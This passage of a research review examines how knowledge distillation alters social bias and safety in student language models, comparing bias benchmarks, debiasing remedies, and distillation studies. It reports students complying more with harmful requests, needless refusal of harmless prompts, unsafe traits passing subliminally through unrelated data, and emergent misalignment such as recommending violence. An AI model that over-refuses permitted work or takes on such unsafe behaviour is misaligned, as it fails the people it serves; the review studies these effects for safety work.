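*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped responses to 10.5% of benign prompts, compared with 4.9% for instruction-tuned models. With another type of prompt, the rates were 8.8% and 1.8%. Toxicity differed less, at 20.3% for the distilled models and 17.7% for the instruction-tuned ones on benign prompts. These results can't show whether distillation introduced the stereotypes or passed them on from the teacher, because the distilled models were compared with instruction-tuned models rather than with the teacher.

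Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, tested Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters after pruning and quantization. Quantization mostly preserved the original models' behavior. Heavy pruning by the simplest method reduced toxicity almost to zero, but only because the output was no longer coherent language. On BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, the pruned models became less accurate and more biased even when the text gave the answer. Testing only generated text could therefore have made the pruned models seem less biased than they were, which is one more reason for caution about the lower toxicity that Xu and Hu found in their distilled students.

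BBQ would suit distilled models too, because it includes questions whose correct answer contradicts a stereotype. Students seem most likely to differ from their teachers on those questions. In experiments on reducing bias, Cheng and colleagues found that students generally agreed with their teachers on familiar kinds of examples but often diverged on unfamiliar ones. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) warns that compression can change social bias in ways that standard performance measures miss.

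Newer evaluations of compressed models don't always include distillation. For example, *LVLM-Compress-Bench* (Kundu, Bhiwandiwalla and colleagues, 2025) includes tests of gender and racial bias in models that process both images and text, but the only compression method it covers is quantization.

### Comparison of the studies

| Study | Teacher | Student | Measure | Change from teacher to student | From-scratch control |
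|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa | DistilBERT, DistilRoBERTa | Sentence probability, pronoun ranking, WEAT | Mostly more bias | No |
| Hessenthaler and colleagues | BERT | 1 to 12 layers, widths of 96 to 768 | Sentence-pair tests, WEAT, SEAT | Often more bias with 6 to 12 layers, mostly less with very few | None reported |
| Xu and Hu | GPT-2 | 4 to 10 blocks | WinoBias, StereoSet | Less bias on WinoBias, little change on StereoSet | Unmatched (DialoGPT) |
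| Gonçalves and Strubell | BERT, RoBERTa | DistilBERT, DistilRoBERTa | CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, SEAT | Mostly less bias in DistilBERT, mixed in DistilRoBERTa | Unmatched (Pythia) |
| Zakizadeh and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa | DistilBERT, DistilRoBERTa | DiFair | Less bias on neutral sentences, weaker knowledge of gender | No |
| Gee and colleagues | BERT | Seven smaller models | Worst-group accuracy | Mostly worse on MultiNLI and court opinions, mostly better on CivilComments | Unclear |
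| Leteno and colleagues | BERT | DistilBERT | Gap between men and women in occupation prediction | Similar, sometimes smaller where the imbalance is greatest | No |
| *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* | Reasoning model | Distilled reasoning models | Rate of stereotyped responses | Unknown; higher than in instruction-tuned models | No |

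## Finding the cause and reducing the effect

A student may confuse two concepts because it is too small, because the distillation loss leads it to, or because its teacher already confused them. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the wrong remedy can do harm. For example, making a student copy its teacher more closely helps only if the teacher handles conflict cases well.

Some remedies also improve a bias score without helping the student tell the concepts apart, for example by weakening its knowledge of gender. To show that a remedy has restored a distinction, a tester needs to see accuracy rise on conflict cases without falling on ordinary ones.

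### Size

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, trained versions of DistilBERT with different numbers of layers. They used six SEAT tests to measure how each version associated gender with careers and family, mathematics and art, or science and art. Students with fewer layers tended to have higher average scores (the correlation between number of layers and average score was −0.82). They conclude that limited capacity makes gender bias worse.

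The study varied only depth, so its result does not test the theory that narrower layers merge related concepts. It also reports no control networks trained from scratch, so the trend may hold for small networks in general, not only distilled ones.

The most direct remedy is to use a larger student. If the student has to stay small, the developer can weight conflict cases more heavily in training. In the linear example with 1% conflict cases, counting each one 20 times raises their effective share to 0.20/1.19, or 17%. The variance of the difference between the two concepts rises from 0.02 to 0.34, so the student is much more likely to keep that difference, though it may have to drop something else.

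### Finding conflict cases with early readouts

Weighting conflict cases normally requires someone to label them. Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, find likely ones automatically. Networks tend to pick up simple, misleading clues in their early layers. The researchers therefore attach a small extra classifier to an early layer of the student and retrain it after every pass through the data. If this classifier gets an example right, the example keeps a weight of 1. If it gets the example wrong, the student's imitation loss on that example is multiplied by

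$$w = e^{\beta c^{\alpha}}$$

where $c$ is the difference between the classifier's two highest probabilities, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, a mistake made with probabilities of 90% and 10% gets a weight of about 25, and one made with 55% and 45% gets a weight of 1.5. If the early layers confidently label a male nurse a surgeon, the teacher's answer for him therefore counts 25 times as much as usual. Confidence matters because only 10% to 20% of the early mistakes came from the groups that the student handled worst.

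The table shows accuracy on two tasks. In Waterbirds, a network has to tell land birds from water birds, and about 95% of the training photographs show the bird against a matching background. In CelebA, it has to recognize blond hair, and blond men are the conflict cases. The teacher is a ResNet50 trained with group labels to do well on its worst group, and every other model is a ResNet18.

| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
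|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.6% | 91.4% | 92.7% | 90.0% |
| Small, trained on labels | 75.0% | 33.8% | 95.9% | 44.1% |
| Small, trained with group labels | 87.0% | 81.1% | 93.0% | 86.4% |
| Distilled, half labels and half teacher | 87.9% | 67.9% | 95.6% | 62.0% |
| Distilled, teacher only | 88.6% | 84.9% | 93.7% | 84.4% |
| Distilled with a copied last layer | 90.1% | 87.5% | 92.8% | 89.5% |
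| Distilled with early readouts | 92.1% | 89.8% | 93.2% | 89.6% |

The small model trained on labels alone is a poor control because it differs from the teacher in both size and training goal. The small model trained with group labels is a better control, and it falls 10 points short of the teacher on the worst group in Waterbirds and 4 points short in CelebA. Size therefore explains much less of the deficit than the first comparison suggests.

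Early readouts probably restored a lost distinction in Waterbirds. Both average and worst-group accuracy rose, and the student classified birds on the wrong background (92.1% and 90.6%) about as well as birds on the right one (94.1% and 89.8%). The CelebA result is less clear. The model trained on labels had the highest average accuracy, so part of the improvement for blond men may come from calling more people blond, which a lower threshold could also achieve.

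On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task with misleading negative words, early readouts raised worst-group accuracy to 78.9%, slightly above the teacher's 77.7%. But the comparison models were suspiciously weak. The DistilBERT that Tiwari and colleagues trained on labels averaged only 50.7%, whereas Gee and colleagues reached 80.1% with DistilBERT on the same task. The method also isn't fully automatic, because Tiwari and colleagues chose its settings using validation examples labeled by group.

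*Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (2023) copies the teacher's final layer into the student, freezes it, and trains the rest of the student to produce features that work with it. The final layer determines how much each feature counts towards the answer, so freezing it prevents the student from learning to give the background more weight there. The method's worst-group results are nearly as good as those of early readouts, and they also suggest that it restores the distinction.

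### The distillation loss

Ahn and colleagues also looked for the cause in DistilBERT's training loss, which has three terms. The first makes the student match the teacher's probabilities, the second makes it predict missing words from the text itself, and the third aligns its hidden states with the teacher's. They retrained the student without either the first or the third term, removing one at a time, on 30% of the original text.

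With all three terms, the average SEAT score was 0.992. Removing the hidden-state term hardly changed it (0.960), but removing the term for the teacher's probabilities lowered it to 0.670. Removing that term also lowered the student's average on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 76.7 to 75.2. Ahn and colleagues conclude that imitating the teacher improves general ability and increases gender bias.

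The individual scores are less convincing than the average. Almost three quarters of the net fall comes from one test of the link between male and female names and mathematics and art, where the score fell from 1.428 to 0.139. When the test used pronouns and similar words instead of names, the score for the same link rose from 0.907 to 1.153. The corresponding score for science rose from 0.534 to 0.852. The six scores average 0.697 rather than the reported 0.670. With one score per version and no measure of variation between seeds, the experiment is weak evidence that the imitation term ties gender more closely to these subjects.

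Imitation had the opposite effect in experiments by Tiwari and colleagues. Training the student only to imitate the teacher, without the true labels, raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 84.9% on Waterbirds and from 62.0% to 84.4% on CelebA. Unlike BERT, their teacher had been trained to resist the misleading clue, whereas a student could still fit the labels better by using it. Whether the imitation term helps or harms therefore seems to depend on whether the teacher or the training data is more biased.

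### Blending gendered words

Ahn and colleagues kept the imitation term but changed what the student learns about gendered words. They used a list of ten pairs, such as "he" and "she". Whenever one of these words appears, the student receives a blend of the two words as input and a blend of the teacher's logits for them as its target:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_{\text{male}} + (1-\lambda)x_{\text{female}}, \qquad \bar{y} = \lambda y_{\text{male}} + (1-\lambda)y_{\text{female}}$$

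Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Other words stay as they are. This is a form of mixup, a general technique for training networks on blends of examples.

The average SEAT score fell from 0.992 to 0.738, lower than the 0.836 of a student whose teacher had been debiased first. The GLUE average stayed at 76.7, although five of the eight tasks got slightly worse. A gain of 2.2 points on one task made up for most of those losses.

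Most of the improvement comes from the blended words themselves. On the three tests with pronouns and similar words, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.27. On the three tests with names, it fell only from 1.34 to 1.20, and the list contains just one pair of names. If the student had learned to separate gender from mathematics or careers, the scores for names should have improved more. The method mostly lowers a score, possibly by making "he" and "she" harder to tell apart. Testing the student on sentences that reveal a person's gender, such as those in DiFair, would show whether it can still use that information.

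### Temperature

Raising the temperature is the simplest change to the loss. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that it made students fairer on photographs as well as on social media posts. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet18 student with a ResNet50 teacher to recognize smiles in CelebA, and compared its predictions for younger and older people.

| Model | Equalized odds difference (points) | Demographic parity difference (points) |
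|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4.69 | 9.41 |
| From-scratch control | 6.11 | 10.60 |
| Student, temperature 1 | 6.02 | 9.97 |
| Student, temperature 10 | 4.98 | 8.86 |
| Student, temperature 20 | 5.12 | 9.28 |
| Student, temperature 40 | 6.05 | 10.12 |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups in how often the model predicts a smile. By this measure, the student at a temperature of 10 is fairer than its teacher, but the measure is calculated without the correct answers. In the training photographs, 50.8% of younger people and 47.1% of older people smile, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap of almost 4 points there. On equalized odds, which compares error rates, the student recovered about 80% of the difference between the control and the teacher but did not surpass the teacher. The HateXplain student did surpass its teacher for gender.

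A higher temperature also makes the student match how confident the teacher is on easy cases. Suppose the teacher's logit for "smiling" exceeds its logit for "not smiling" by 9 in one photograph and by 6 in another. The teacher's probabilities for "smiling" are 99.99% and 99.75% at a temperature of 1, but 71% and 65% at 10.

At a higher temperature, the student also copies more of the teacher's weaknesses. At a temperature of 2, an ImageNet student's accuracy differed significantly from its teacher's on 314 classes, more than three times as many as at 10. A developer should therefore raise the temperature only after checking that the teacher does better on conflict cases than the student.

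Above a temperature of 20, the benefit faded, and at 40 the CelebA student was almost as unfair as the control. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou attribute this to the teacher's probabilities becoming nearly uniform and carrying little information. Their loss, as written, also lacks the usual factor $T^2$, so the students may have learned less from the teacher.

Temperature seems to restore some of what the student lost, because the two groups' error rates moved closer together while accuracy held up. It is less clear whether the student stopped using age as a clue, because the effect also appeared on Trifeature, a collection of artificial images. Every shape in Trifeature is equally common in every color, so the student had no link between the two to unlearn, yet its equalized odds difference between colors still fell from 1.67 to 1.01 points. Part of the benefit may therefore be a general reduction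 in uneven errors.

### Bias inherited from the teacher

In the face classification experiment by Ojha and colleagues, the student became unfair by imitating its teacher, although a network trained on the same photographs without a teacher was fair. The unfairness must therefore have come through the teacher's probabilities.

The researchers explain this with a linear classifier. A student trained on labels only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, and many boundaries do that. A student trained to match the teacher's logits has to satisfy

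$$w_S \cdot x_i + b_S = w_T \cdot x_i + b_T$$

for every example $x_i$, where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and bias of the student $S$ and the teacher $T$. If the inputs have $m$ dimensions and the student sees $m+1$ suitably independent examples, the only solution is the teacher's own weights. The student then makes the same mistakes as the teacher, even on inputs unlike any it has seen.

In practice, student networks copy their teachers only partly. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to give the same answer when an image's colors change, which it did 92.5% of the time. A student trained without the teacher did so 71.3% of the time, and a distilled student did so 82.1% of the time, although it never saw the altered images during training. Useful properties can pass to a student in the same way as harmful ones.

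The first remedy is therefore to correct the teacher. *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that students had significantly better worst-group accuracy when their teachers' last layer had been retrained on equal numbers of examples from each group. Distilling from several uncorrected teachers, by contrast, lowered worst-group accuracy by up to 10%. Retraining the last layer can restore a distinction only if the teacher's earlier layers still contain it.

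### Does debiasing survive distillation?

Debiasing a teacher network does not guarantee that its student will also be debiased. Cheng and colleagues found in October 2025 that students often diverge from their teachers on hard examples that break a misleading pattern. On these examples, the networks differed most in their middle and later layers. They warn that a student may amplify the bias that remains in a partly debiased teacher.

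Debiasing transferred best when teacher and student were similar in size. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried distilling in steps, with each student teaching a slightly smaller one. They also tried training both teacher and student on better data, and starting the student with some of the teacher's weights. The table shows how far students fell short of their teachers on average.

| Training | Shortfall on ordinary examples (points) | Shortfall on hard examples (points) | Reported difference in reliance on the pattern |
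|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Distillation in steps | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

The last column may be unreliable. The measure is the gap in performance between ordinary and hard examples, so losing 5.1 points on ordinary examples and 7.3 on hard ones should widen it by 2.2 points. The reported 12.7 is instead close to the sum of the two losses, as are the figures in the other rows. Subtracting gives 3.1 for better data, 2.3 for distillation in steps and 1.8 for the teacher's weights.

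By that calculation, none of the remedies clearly reduced reliance on the misleading pattern. Better data brought students 1.9 points closer to their teachers on hard examples and 2.8 points closer on ordinary ones. Some of this gain in accuracy may come from restored distinctions between concepts, but much of it looks like a general improvement.

### Changing the teacher's answers

A developer can edit the teacher's predictions before the student sees them, instead of retraining the teacher. Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) did this in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, while distilling GPT-2 into a model with half as many layers. They copied each training text with the gendered words swapped and combined the teacher's predictions for the two versions. Suppose the teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 10% after "She works as a" and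 2% after "He works as a" (invented figures). Averaging the two would give the student a target of 6% for both. The version that worked best took the higher score for each word and rescaled the results. The researchers also added the swapped texts to the training data.

The teacher and student models continued the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about 18 groups of occupations. Each model's score compares how many continuations leaned male and how many leaned female. It is the smaller count divided by the larger, so 1 means perfect balance. The teacher scored 0.561 and an ordinary student 0.492. Changing the teacher's answers raised the student's score to 0.565, adding swapped texts instead raised it to 0.748, and doing both raised it to 0.901. The student's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose only from 40.9 to 41.7.

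The improvement did not extend to other tests. On a test similar to SEAT, the association between gender and careers or family grew from 0.31 to 0.53. Gupta and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict occupations from the student's internal representation of short biographies. The average gap between men and women in correct predictions was 0.100 for the ordinary student and 0.102 for the corrected one. Deleting gendered words from the biographies reduced the gap to 0.066 without lowering accuracy. Role reversal changes what the student writes, which may be what a developer wants, but these results don't show that it restores a distinction between gender and occupation.

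*Fair Distillation* (Delobelle and Berendt, 2022) uses a simpler rule. Wherever the teacher predicts a missing word, its probabilities for "he" and "she" are replaced with their average, regardless of context. If a sentence about someone's brother leads the teacher to give "he" 90% and "she" 2%, the student's target becomes 46% for each. The student can still learn the correct pronoun from the text, because the loss also includes ordinary word prediction, but the averaged targets make this harder.

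The main English score compares how strongly a model links well-paid jobs with "he" and "she", after correcting for its general preference for either word. It fell from 1.16 in BERT to −0.16 in the new student. But the public DistilBERT, trained without the rule, already scored −0.27, so the fall can't be attributed to the rule. The new student did worse than DistilBERT on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical (38.5 against 51.3), but the two students also differed in training text and starting weights.

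A Dutch version shows more clearly what the rule does. "She" ranked above "he" for 15 occupations instead of one, but the corrected score was nearly the same as the teacher's (1.14 against 1.13). Delobelle and Berendt explain that the rule changes the overall preference for "he" but still lets the context affect each prediction. The rule therefore lowers some bias scores without separating gender from occupation, and it could weaken the student's knowledge of gender.

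### An order of diagnosis

Most of the evidence for a diagnosis comes from comparing the teacher, same-size student, small student and control. A tester can work down the table and start with the first pattern that fits. Thresholds come first because they are the easiest to correct. The teacher comes before the student because a higher temperature, a copied last layer and early readouts all make the student depend more on the teacher. Causes can combine, so the tester should repeat the comparison after each remedy.

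| Pattern of results | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between ordinary and conflict cases disappears when each model predicts every label at its true rate | Decision thresholds | Keep the adjusted thresholds |
| A stereotype score rises, but the student matches the teacher on conflict cases | A stronger association without confusion | Add texts with swapped gendered words if the association itself is harmful |
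| The student fails mainly on conflict cases that the teacher also gets wrong | Inherited bias | Retrain the teacher's last layer on balanced data and distill again |
| The teacher does well, but the same-size student does about as badly as the small one | The distillation loss or data | Put more weight on the teacher and try temperatures up to about 10 |
| The same-size student does well, the small student and control do equally badly, and a probe trained on conflict cases can still separate the concepts | Small size, with the distinction present but poorly used | Retrain the student's last layer on balanced data |
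| The same-size student does well, the small student and control do equally badly, and the probe can't separate the concepts | Small size, with the distinction lost | Use a larger student or give conflict cases more weight |
| The same-size student does well, but the small student does worse than its control | Too large a difference in size between teacher and student | Distill in steps or use a smaller teacher |

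## Distilling an aligned frontier model

A company that distills its best model wants the student to keep both the teacher's abilities and its judgment about when to help and when to decline. That judgment depends on distinguishing concepts that are correlated in ordinary data, as gender and occupation are, so a student could lose those distinctions with little change in its average scores.

### How the student learns

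The most common method, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to train the student on text that the teacher wrote (off-policy distillation). Once deployed, the student has to continue its own text, including mistakes that the teacher would not have made. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by training the student on text it wrote itself. Small students can learn more from the short reasoning of a weaker model than from the long reasoning of a frontier model.

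Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* that distillation research has focused more on student models' task performance than on their safety. Most of the safety experiments use open students with no more than 14 billion parameters. They also tend to compare a student with itself before distillation, which shows what distillation changed but not whether the student entangles concepts more than its teacher does.

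### Three distinctions at risk

| Distinction | What usually goes together | Conflict case |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | Violent words and bad intentions | A harmless question that contains violent words |
| Helping and agreeing | Good answers and agreement, because users are often right | A user who is sure of a wrong answer |
| Caution and refusal | Risky subjects and refusals | A question about medicines that deserves an answer with a warning |

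*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as an example of the first kind of conflict case. The question is about stopping a computer program, but a model that reacts to the words may refuse it. Such needless refusals often become more common when developers train a model to refuse a larger share of harmful requests.

A refusal rate on harmful requests alone therefore can't show whether a student still separates the two kinds. A standard measure from signal detection theory combines it with the refusal rate on harmless requests:

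$$d' = z(\text{refusal rate on harmful requests}) - z(\text{refusal rate on harmless requests})$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into the matching point on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2.05. In the invented example below, both students refuse fewer harmful requests than the teacher.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
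| Teacher | 98% | 6% | 3.6 |
| Student A | 90% | 1% | 3.6 |
| Student B | 90% | 6% | 2.8 |

Student A answers more requests of both kinds than the teacher does, but it separates the two kinds just as well. Student B separates them less well. Student A may still be too dangerous to release, but changing the threshold could fix that.

### When safe answers make a student less safe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to transfer the safety behavior of OpenAI's o1-mini to three open models by training them on its answers to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They had to use text because o1-mini's output probabilities are not available. They then counted the three models' unsafe answers to 3,150 other prompts. o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts.

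| Student | Before distillation | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students gave more unsafe answers after copying the safer teacher. Repeated runs confirmed the increase for Gemma and Qwen, but the increase for Llama could have been due to chance. Size doesn't explain the pattern well. The share of unsafe answers also rose by 8.4 percentage points in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and by 6.8 points in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, but by only 0.9 points in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

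Some of the increase in unsafe answers may come from better language skills. After training, Qwen3 8B gave fewer unintelligible answers and more unsafe ones in Swahili and Javanese. A model can't comply with a prompt it doesn't understand, so its original safety in those languages was partly due to poor comprehension.

The last column excludes what Zhang and colleagues call boundary answers, such as a careful discussion of a controversial historical event. These made up a third of the teacher's answers. Trained without them, two students became safer than before distillation, which suggests that nuanced answers taught the students to engage with dangerous prompts but not where to stop. But the reduced training set was also much smaller, and training on a random sample of the same size would show how much that mattered. Zhang and colleagues report no test of needless refusal, so the students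 trained on simple refusals may just have learned to refuse more often, even when a prompt is harmless.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a concurrent study, *To distill or not to distill*, which found that students became less safe whether they learned from the teacher's text or its probabilities. The decline was about 50% greater with probabilities, which is surprising because they carry more information about the teacher's judgment. The study links the decline to greater uncertainty in the student's word choices on safety tests.

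### How much of the loss comes from imitation

Almost any further training can weaken a model's safety training, so these experiments need a control trained on the same prompts without a teacher. Budathoki and colleagues included one when they distilled larger models into three small safety-trained models from the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. The control learned only from the reference answers, while the distilled student learned half from those answers and half from the teacher. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests on two tests.

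| Student | Test | Before | Control | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Every distilled student became more compliant with harmful requests. In three of the six comparisons, the control, which had only ordinary training on harmless text, became slightly more compliant than the student, so ordinary training accounts for the whole increase. Imitation clearly added to the increase for Llama on HarmBench and probably did for Gemma on the same test. For Llama on SORRY-Bench, ordinary training accounts for about half of the small increase.

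These figures come from training in a chat format, with special markers around the user's and the model's turns. When only the teacher or only the student used the markers, harmful compliance in Llama and Gemma never rose by more than 2.3 points. Formatting can therefore matter more than whether the student learns from a teacher or from reference answers.

The researchers also subtracted the students' average activation on harmless prompts from their average on harmful ones to find a "refusal direction". After distillation in the chat format, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.75 with the old one. The distance between the two averages fell by about half in Gemma, 30% in Qwen and 9% in Llama.

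That looks like a student beginning to merge harmful and harmless requests, but the evidence is indirect. If activations within each group also moved closer together, a probe could separate the groups as well as before. The harmless prompts came from the same collection as the training data and covered different subjects from the harmful ones, so the direction may partly separate subjects rather than intentions. Harmful and harmless prompts matched by subject would be a better test.

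Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, compared distilled students with a similar control on BBQ questions that don't give enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is to decline. Distillation turned 10% to 15% of the original Gemma 2 2B's correct refusals into answers that named someone, compared with 6% to 10% in the control. The single runs of Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) showed a similar difference, 6.5% against 2.8%.

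The other two models were less informative because their refusals were unstable to begin with. OLMo-2 1B was the least stable, with 27% of its refusals becoming stereotyped answers when only the random sampling changed. A tester who ran each model only once would have blamed distillation for changes that sampling alone causes in the original model.

### When the teacher corrects the student's own answers

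Distillation can also make a student safer. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher trained for safety from the start. A student of the same size wrote answers to safety prompts, and the teacher corrected its predictions at every word. The student and a model that had not been distilled then received the same ordinary safety training. After further training on school mathematics, the rate of successful attacks rose by 5.0 percentage points for the student and 11.6 points for the other model.

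On-policy distillation preserved safety better than copying the teacher's text, perhaps because it corrects the student's own mistakes. But the students in these experiments were as large as the teacher or larger, so the experiments showed that imitation can transfer safe behavior but did not test whether the behavior survives compression.

A student can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better than its teacher. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher so strongly towards refusal that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The teacher's students, which also learned on-policy, became safer without acquiring this over-refusal. Transfer can also fail. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), a student learned from two teachers, one more cautious and one more expressive, and did not fully acquire either quality.

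### Needless refusal

*FalseReject* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 1B complied with harmless prompts that look dangerous 78% of the time, while Llama 3.1 405B did so only 56% of the time. One might expect the reverse if small students confused harmless requests with harmful ones. In *aiXamine* (2025), distilled models also generally answered more harmless prompts, although larger models did better than smaller ones within two families.

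None of these comparisons shows that the students judge requests better. A model that has lost part of its safety training will also answer more harmless prompts, as Student A does in the invented example. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure how often a teacher and its own student refuse harmful prompts and matched harmless ones.

The wording of the training answers has a clearer effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on explicit refusals with models trained only on the reasons for refusing. The models trained on reasons alone refused the fewest harmless requests and were about as safe as the others. This held for models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and answer length didn't explain it. A developer who keeps only a teacher's short refusals, as in the last column of the o1-mini experiment, may therefore get fewer unsafe answers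 but more needless refusals.

Rath found an extreme case of this trade-off. He trained students with 1.7 billion parameters on data in which 1% to 7% of the examples were correct refusals. He then gave them science questions that always had an answer, with "Cannot be determined" as an extra option. The students chose that option for 63% to 95% of the questions, compared with 14% for the original model. Without the extra option, most of the students answered as accurately as the original.

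The students had learned to decline whenever they could, rather than only when declining was appropriate. This failure to separate the two situations improved every ordinary fairness score. The training examples caused it, since a control model of the same size that was not trained on them chose the extra option for only 3% of the questions.

Refusal can also depend on how a model words its reasoning instead of on the request. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On prompts that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, its first sentence of reasoning largely determined whether it refused, and sentences with nearly the same meaning led to opposite results. Another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reacted to the same sentences in much the same way. This sensitivity to wording may therefore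 come from DeepSeek-R1 itself, and testing DeepSeek-R1 on those sentences would show whether it does.

### Agreement and moral concepts

No study appears to have compared a teacher and its student on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of helping them. The closest evidence comes from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), in which further training on harmful or misleading data hardly changed sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B but increased it greatly in Ministral 3 14B. This suggests that a small model is not necessarily more prone to sycophancy than a larger one.

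*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides some evidence on how size affects the separation of moral concepts inside a model. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of six concepts (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity) to distinguish sentences about that concept from neutral sentences. The average cosine between the six probe directions was 0.262 in OLMo-2 1B and 0.240 in OLMo-2 7B, which is twice as wide (4,096 dimensions instead of 2,048).

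If lack of space caused this overlap, halving the width should increase it by about 40%, but it was only 9% higher in the smaller model. A matched set of concepts unrelated to morality had an average cosine of 0.013 in that model. Most of the overlap therefore seems to reflect something the moral concepts share.

The two models also differ in depth, and neither was distilled from the other. Each concept has only 32 pairs of training sentences, so the measured directions are noisy, which lowers the cosines.

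### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can acquire a trait from its teacher through text unrelated to that trait, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning. For example, a teacher trained to prefer owls can pass on that preference through lists of numbers if both models started from the same weights.

A simple case shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose that a teacher and a student both start from weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small step $u = -\epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta_0)$ to reduce some loss $\ell$, such as the loss on sentences about loving owls. On unrelated inputs, its outputs change by approximately $Ju$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to the weights. The student then takes one gradient step, of size $\eta$, to match those outputs:

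$$v = \eta J^\top J u, \qquad u \cdot v = \eta\|Ju\|^2 \geq 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's. To a first approximation, the step changes the student's loss on the owl sentences by $-(u \cdot v)/\epsilon$, which is zero or negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's preference even though it was trained on no sentences about owls. The result does not give the size of the effect, and it assumes tiny steps, access to the teacher's unfiltered outputs, and identical starting weights.

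Experiments suggest that unsafe traits can pass from teacher to student through distillation. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher with deliberately weakened safety passed on some of the weakness through harmless training data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers filtered the student agents' training data, but unsafe traits still became 34 percentage points more common in one setting. In another, they were 20 points more common than in a control, with large differences between runs.

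Merging, in which the student loses a distinction that the teacher makes, differs from subliminal learning, in which the student picks up a trait that the teacher already has. Testing the teacher can usually show which one occurred, because a teacher that separates harmful requests from harmless ones has no confusion between them to pass on. Subliminal learning is less likely in a small student with its own starting weights than in one made by pruning the teacher, because the pruned student inherits many of the teacher's weights.

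### Does narrow training spread further in small models?

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behavior from narrow training to unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to recommend violence. If smaller models merged more of their concepts, bad behavior might spread further in them.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the reverse. They trained 13 models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a version trained on secure code. Behavior on unrelated questions tended to worsen more in larger models (a correlation of 0.67). Of the 12 open models, only two showed this effect in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. When the training data was reckless medical advice instead of code, the correlation with size was 0.90.

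The evidence for insecure code depends heavily on a few very large models. Two are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and the size of a third, GPT-4o, is an estimate. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size in eight models of 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, using 13 training datasets. Ministral 3 14B changed the most, and the larger Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed. The two studies are compatible if size matters mainly above 200 billion parameters.

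*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) bears more directly on entanglement, because it found that misalignment spread most to prompts whose activations, before training, were close to those of the training data. If distillation moved harmless subjects closer to harmful ones, the student should be more vulnerable to this spread than its teacher. A tester could measure those distances in a teacher and its student before any harmful training. Existing studies compare models of different sizes, not students with their teachers, so they can't settle whether distillation has this effect.

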